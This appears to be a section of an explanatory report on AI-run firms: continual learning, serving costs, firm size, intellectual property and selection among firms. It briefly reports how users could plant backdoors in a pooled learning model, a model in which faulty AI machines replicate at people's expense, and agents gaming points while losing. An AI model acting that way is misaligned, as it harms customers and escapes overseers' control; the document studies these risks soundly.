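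Researchers disagreed about how hard the problem was. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, while Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought Google's much-praised new approach probably just made models forget a little less. Greenblatt, commenting under Patel's post, thought AIs could learn much as people do, by noticing what went well or badly and updating on it, but that they were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples. He added that if learning efficiently takes a lot of compute, Patel's superintelligence might not arrive so quickly.

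In December 2025, Patel took up a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents could work and then bring their lessons back to a "hive mind", which would distill them in batches. This resembles the cycle in the essay, but with periodic training instead of constant communication. Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

Patel returned to the subject in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He reused the saxophone class, this time with an infinite queue of students, to show that at some point experience has to go into the brain. He now distinguished between updating one customer's copy of the weights and pooling many separately updated copies. He conceded that pooling "may be technically more challenging" but was confident that someone would solve it. The results on merging suggest he was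 right to separate the two.

Pooling also creates a security problem. Patel asked how a developer could stop users from planting backdoors or other malicious tendencies in a model that learns from all of them. In an automated firm, a dishonest supplier could try to teach one copy that handles purchasing to accept bad terms, and the next merge might spread that behavior to every other copy. Testing the model before release wouldn't catch this, so Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. Copies that learn separately would also stop being identical, which weakens his argument that they would all share the same aims.

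### The cost of a private model

A model that has learned one company's business may also be expensive to run because it benefits less from batching. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them. If thousands of sequences (separate streams of text) use the same weights, the chip can fetch them once for all of the sequences.

Patel works this out from a lecture by Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX. In the notes for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, the time for each step is whichever is longer, the arithmetic or the fetching. Leaving out the cache, these are roughly:

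arithmetic time = *B* × *N*(active) / *C*

fetching time = *N*(total) / *M*

*B* is the number of sequences running at once, *C* is how fast the chip calculates and *M* is how fast it can fetch weights. *N*(total) counts all the model's parameters and *N*(active) only those it uses for each token. The chip is fully busy once the arithmetic takes at least as long as the fetching, which happens when

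*B* ≥ (*C*/*M*) × (*N*(total)/*N*(active))

For DeepSeek V3, Patel puts this at more than 2,400 sequences. The model uses about one in 18 of its parameters for each token, so *C*/*M* would only have to be about 130 to give that number. Shazeer said in his interview that *C*/*M* is in the hundreds for modern hardware.

A company running 240 sequences on its own version of the weights would pay roughly ten times as much per token as one running 2,400. Patel estimates that a single user might pay more than 100 times as much. This fits the formulas, because a chip serving one sequence fetches each active weight, uses it once and then waits for the next, so it does less computation than it could by a factor of about *C*/*M*.

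Large organisations therefore have an advantage, since only they have enough employees and agents to keep a private model busy. Patel says this holds only if learning about a company requires changing all the weights. If the knowledge fits in a low-rank adapter, thousands of small companies can share one base model and the penalty mostly goes away.

The same arithmetic limits how finely Patel's firm can specialise. If it runs a million sequences and each specialist needs 2,400 of them, it can efficiently run only about 400 different specialists of this kind. Smaller distilled models that use all their parameters would need hundreds of sequences each, so the firm could run more of them, but it still couldn't efficiently run a different model for every job.

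### Data, intellectual property and lock-in

If anyone can copy talent, a firm needs some other advantage over its competitors, which Patel expects to be intellectual property. General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, or in his scenario run AIs that are just as good, but it can't get Tesla's self-driving model or the driving data behind it without stealing them. Dean described a similar arrangement for Google: a shared model with private modules trained on internal data that nobody outside the company can use.

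Diminishing returns would weaken this advantage between large rivals. If the millionth copy learns almost nothing new, a firm with a million copies in the field would know little more than one with half a million. A newcomer with no data would be at a much greater disadvantage.

By August 2026, Patel thought AI labs would gain an advantage too. A programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code without losing anything. But once a model has spent months learning how a company works, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. The lab could then charge much more. Patel expects customers to resist being locked in, and labs to respond by subsidising those who let models learn from their work, or by refusing their best models to those who don't.

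He had been less worried in December, when he expected rival labs to copy each advance and competition to stay fierce. In August, he predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate, because the best model would get the most work and learn the most from it.

This complicates the essay's claim that a firm's essence will be its intellectual property. If a lab owns the weights, it controls much of what its customer's firm has learned. If the lab pools lessons from all its customers, General Motors could end up using some of what the model learned at Tesla. A company could protect itself by training its own weights, if it is big enough to run them efficiently. It could also keep its knowledge in written notes, which it can take to any supplier, but the notes would leave out whatever the model could only learn by doing the work.

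## Firm size and selection among firms

If a firm can copy a worker for any job, it has little reason to pay another firm's markup. In his essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel asks why other firms would exist, and whether the first company to automate everything would become a conglomerate that takes over the whole economy. He thinks that firms will probably become much larger, but that a single giant firm isn't inevitable.

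### Coase's rule

Patel bases his prediction of larger firms on Coase's theory that a firm keeps taking on tasks until organising one more inside costs as much as buying it on the market. Five hundred years ago, hardly anyone could coordinate office work across thousands of people, so there were few large firms. Staff databases and Slack channels have made such coordination much easier, and Patel expects AI to make it easier still, because exact copies of an AI can share their internal states.

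But the rule compares two costs, and Patel considers AI's effect on only one. Suppose, for illustration, that coordinating a firm's *n*th task costs *n* cents, because each extra task makes the firm slightly harder to manage. Buying a task from outside costs $10 in searching, bargaining and checking, and the work itself costs the same either way.

| | Coordinating the *n*th task inside | Using the market | Tasks the firm takes on |
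|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | *n* cents | $10.00 | 1,000 |
| AI halves the inside cost | *n*/2 cents | $10.00 | 2,000 |
| AI halves both costs | *n*/2 cents | $5.00 | 1,000 |
| AI halves the inside cost and cuts the market cost by three quarters | *n*/2 cents | $2.50 | 500 |

AI could well make markets much easier to use. An agent can compare suppliers far faster than a person can. Hadfield and Koh also describe research on programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Such programs can commit to cooperating even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each side would ordinarily do better by cheating. Two firms' agents might therefore be able to rely on each other without a long contract. If a supplier and its customer rent the same model, their agents are also exact copies and could in principle exchange internal states, as agents within a single firm could.

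Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, try to work out which effect will be stronger. They declare an interest in the answer, having founded a company that builds infrastructure for businesses run with AI agents. They start from a model by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which each layer of management passes on only part of the control it receives. If each of five layers passes on 90%, 59% reaches the bottom. If AI raises each layer's share to 99%, 95% reaches the bottom, and the firm can be larger.

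Klein and Wieczorek expect larger firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing. They expect smaller firms in medicine, law and software, where a company has to keep rebuilding its internal systems as rules and tools change. An outside specialist can spread that cost over hundreds of clients. Common technical standards would also make it cheaper to use many specialists. Linking 100 agents in pairs takes 4,950 connections, while linking each one to a shared protocol takes 100. The saving disappears when the agents' work has to be consistent, as in a bank's core ledger, because someone still has to check each pair.

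The point about spreading costs applies well to small and medium-sized companies, but much less to the firm Patel describes, which could learn a new regulation once and use that knowledge in a million copies. Klein and Wieczorek also argue that a customer can drop a bad supplier at once, whereas office politics and career worries protect a bad internal team. Those career worries may not apply to a department of AIs. Klein and Wieczorek offer their account as a set of predictions and have not yet tested it on data about firms.

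### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind leave the cost of using the market aside and model what happens inside a firm as it grows. (Koh is also Hadfield's co-author.) They separate competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which determines how well productivity holds up as the firm adds workers. In their illustrative example, a firm with *m* workers has

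output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^(*c*−1)

where *L* is the firm's competence and *c* its workers' average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of having more colleagues to keep in step with, and it drags output down whenever *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has

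*m** = 1.75/(1−*c*) − 1

workers. *L* does not appear in this second formula. If every worker became twice as competent, the firm would produce twice as much, but its best size would stay the same.

Imas and colleagues give their human coders a coordination score of 0.75, which makes the best size six. Two firms of six coders produce 59.5 units between them, and one firm of twelve produces 57.2. Putting other scores into the formula gives:

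| Coordination (*c*) | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

Most of the change in firm size comes as the score approaches 1. A firm the size of Google, with 200,000 workers, would need a score of about 0.99999. Above 1, every extra worker makes the others more productive, and in a large enough market a single giant AI firm takes over. Smaller markets can still support human and mixed firms, because demand runs out before size gives a firm a decisive advantage. If AI keeps improving after that, the giant firm needs fewer and fewer agents to meet demand, so its headcount shrinks.

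In these terms, Patel predicts that AI workers will score above 1. Imas and colleagues think this is possible, for much the same reasons, but they consider today's agents poor at coordinating. They cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. Agents trained as a group easily settle into working separately.

Imas and colleagues admit that their formula is a little ad hoc, so the exact sizes matter less than the finding that very smart AI workers need not produce very large firms. The pressure towards the best size can also be weak. In the example, the firm of twelve is twice the best size but loses only 4% of its output, which better data or a stronger market position could easily make up for.

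### Economies of scale

Hadfield and Koh are more inclined to expect concentration. They quote the economist Frank Knight, who observed in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. Economists have since explained why firms stop expanding, citing obstacles such as slow communication, shirking and bureaucracy. Hadfield and Koh think many of these obstacles are specific to humans.

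They add a reason for costs to fall as a firm grows. AI agents produce training data as they work, the data makes them better, and the firm can copy the improvement to every agent. If each extra unit then costs less to make than the last, the biggest producer can undercut everyone else. They argue that using data to improve predictions brings diminishing returns, but that agents would keep learning from more data than any person could absorb. Patel later guessed that the millionth copy of an agent would learn very little, which suggests that returns would diminish here too.

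Firms might also spread into more industries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms merge or split depending on how much it costs to keep different capabilities within one firm. As that cost falls and different markets come to need similar capabilities, the economy jumps from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate almost everywhere. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms don't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers.

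Erdil suggested another economy of scale in Patel's April 2025 interview. A firm with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, and it can also use twice as much compute for training, which makes each copy better. If doubling the chips made each copy 20% more productive, for example, output would be 2.4 times as high. He also noted that an AI has to learn something only once. He thought replication was probably the biggest difference AI would make, apart from the growth in inputs.

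These savings go to whoever trains the model. A company of fifty agents that rents its model from an AI lab gets one trained with all the lab's compute and pays only a small share of the cost. Erdil's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a few enormous labs than a few enormous companies in every industry, unless the labs stop renting out their best models and use them to compete with their customers.

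### Why companies don't evolve

Patel calls evolvability the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones. Branwen notes in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Corporations vary a great deal, with large differences in efficiency that persist for years, and bankruptcy selects among them, but they can't replicate. A division spun off from a large company may have none of what made its parent good, and an acquired company tends to stay as it was. A company may not even stay the same when its founders leave and its staff change. Branwen thinks that, new technology aside, the average corporation is little more efficient than it was fifty years ago.

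Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made much the same argument earlier, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a chief executive can't be copied. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a small advantage can build up over thousands of generations. If the companies descended from a firm hardly resemble it after four generations, the effects of any earlier selection have been lost.

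Yudkowsky uses the Price equation, which gives the change in the average of some trait from one generation to the next. With a term for imperfect copying, it is

change in average *z* = cov(*v*, *z*) + average of (*v* × *d*)

Here *z* is a firm's trait, *v* is its fitness relative to the average, and *d* is the difference between its offspring's trait and its own. The covariance, cov(*v*, *z*), measures the extent to which firms with more of the trait leave more offspring.

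Suppose half of all firms have an efficiency of 10 and half have 6, for an average of 8. The efficient firms have a relative fitness of 1.5 and the others 0.5, so the covariance is 1. If the offspring are exact copies of their parents, *d* is zero. Three quarters of the next generation then have an efficiency of 10 and one quarter have 6, and the average rises to 9. If the offspring all revert to 8 instead, whatever their parents were like, the covariance is still 1, but the second term is −1 and the average does not rise.

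If offspring firms keep a tenth of what set their parents apart, the average rises by only 0.1. A human company that can pass on its handbook but not its people is in roughly this position. AI firms could pass on far more, but they would still have trouble copying a parent's customers, licences and reputation. A clone that enters the same market also has to compete with its parent.

Faithful copying is also not enough to make complicated new things evolve. Yudkowsky points out that people design most of what is complicated about a company. Bankruptcy then adds a few bits of information about which designs worked, whereas biological evolution would have to supply thousands. AI managers would presumably design their firms too, much faster than bankruptcy could select among them. If so, replication would be valuable mainly for preserving and spreading good designs, and evolution in the strict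 sense would contribute less than Patel suggests.

### Where new variety would come from

If the firms in the example keep copying themselves exactly, and the efficient ones keep producing three times as many copies as the others, the average rises from 8 to 9, then to 9.6, then to about 9.9. It never passes 10. Once nearly every firm is a copy of the best one, few differences remain for selection to act on.

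This is a serious objection to Patel's argument, because he wants firms to copy the best workers and teams everywhere. If every company had the same model in every job, they would all be about equally good and would tend to miss the same opportunities. Yudkowsky recommends this uniformity for self-replicating nanomachines, which he wants to be exact copies so that they won't evolve.

Variety is also useful inside a firm. In an example by Imas and colleagues, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm of only coders or only writers has a competence of 1.8, however many it employs, while a firm with an equal mix has a competence of 5. A firm that filled every post with copies of its best coder would therefore have a competence of 1.8, and it would need different kinds of specialists to do better.

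Branwen's idea of copying whole groups of models, which he called "packages of minds", offers a way round the problem because selection could then act on the packages. A standard package might contain a programmer, a manager, a secretary, a financial specialist and a lawyer. The firm would copy the package wherever it needed a new unit, make random changes to each copy and keep the one that performed best. Ten versions of each of the five roles would give 100,000 possible packages, so a firm could have plenty of variety without giving up exact copying.

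Finding the best package would be harder than making it. A unit's profits also depend on luck, its market and the other units, so a firm would need many trials to detect a small improvement. It would also have to keep funding experiments that mostly do worse than the standard package, and a firm under pressure to cut costs might well stop.

If Patel is right that firms will become much larger, there may be fewer of them, which would leave competition with fewer firms to select from. He suggests that a firm might run an evolutionary process on its own departments, giving more capital and compute to those that do well. The firm's managers would then decide what counts as doing well.

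### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study a case in which selection among copies goes badly for people. Firms in their model buy machines and decide how much electricity to give them. The AI in each machine decides how to split the machine's output between more machines and goods for people. Each machine loads its own software onto the machines it builds.

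Suppose a machine produces three units a year. An efficient machine builds one replacement and makes two units of consumer goods. A copying error creates a few machines that build 1.1 replacements and make 1.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell them apart, the faulty machines get the same electricity, and their number grows by 10% a generation while the others only replace themselves. Starting at one in a thousand, the faulty machines would be the majority after about 73 generations. Machines that build even more machines could then displace them.

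With perfect information, the market can prevent this, because the faulty machines fetch a low price, firms give them less electricity, and they die out. Ely and Szentes prove that if the information is even slightly imperfect, some fault is small enough to spread. A smaller fault gives a machine a smaller advantage in reproducing, but buyers' chance of noticing the fault shrinks much faster. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines, and people consume nothing.

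I read this as a warning about small errors rather than a forecast. The result depends on machines passing on their own faults indefinitely. A firm that installed every new copy from a checked master file would stop most faults after one generation. But Patel's firm constantly merges what its copies have learned back into the central model, so it would have to distinguish the changes worth passing on from the faults.

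Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are less worried about selection in general. In *The Selfish Machine*, they argue that when intelligent people with foresight choose which AIs to reproduce, they can select for traits such as docility, even in a ruthless market. They accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Ely and Szentes give a reason to doubt that foresight is enough, because buyers can select only for what they can see. A fully automated firm would also have no people inside it to choose.

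### Could one firm run everything?

Patel and his two collaborators had often argued about whether central planning would work after AGI. In the April 2025 interview, Besiroglu gave reasons to expect it to work better than it has in the past. Sensors could collect information everywhere and send it to one place for processing, and the model doing the planning could be orders of magnitude larger than the ones doing the work, whereas a human chief executive's brain is the same size as everyone else's. Erdil added that AI workers might not need the incentives that markets provide. Erdil still guessed that central planning was "probably not optimal", though he didn't think anyone had worked through the question in detail.

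Their main doubt was that an economy gets more complicated as its planners get better. Patel suggested that Apple, with its current computers, could probably plan the economy of the ancient city of Uruk and might even improve it, but it couldn't plan today's world economy.

Branwen's objection would apply even to a planner with unlimited compute. He distinguishes a fast inner process, which can learn from detailed feedback but may optimize for the wrong thing, from a slow outer one that measures what matters. In one of his examples, DeepMind trained AI agents to play capture the flag. The agents learned quickly from points scored during each game, but an agent can collect points while its team loses, so the researchers also selected among the agents based on wins.

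A company's internal targets can differ from its real purpose. A department can raise its number of daily users for years without making anything people will pay for. Profit and loss eventually expose the mistake, but the feedback is very crude. A company that goes bankrupt has made perhaps billions of decisions and gets a single bit of feedback on all of them. Branwen therefore expects firms to rely more on planning as planning improves, but he thinks they will still need some outside check as long as their targets differ from their purpose.

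Patel expects planning inside a firm to beat market competition in the short run, and he expects larger firms to gain an advantage as AI improves. But a firm that grows too large risks losing touch with what its customers want. A firm that owned the whole economy would have no competitors to lose to and no outside prices to compare with its own.

The argument gives a reason to think that such a firm would be inefficient, but not that it couldn't exist. Branwen observes that a company like Sears can take decades to fail, and his example of an economy without the outside check is the Soviet Union, which lasted about seventy years. A giant firm that had slowly become inefficient would fail only if other firms could still enter its markets, and a new firm would need compute, data and customers that the giant might already control.
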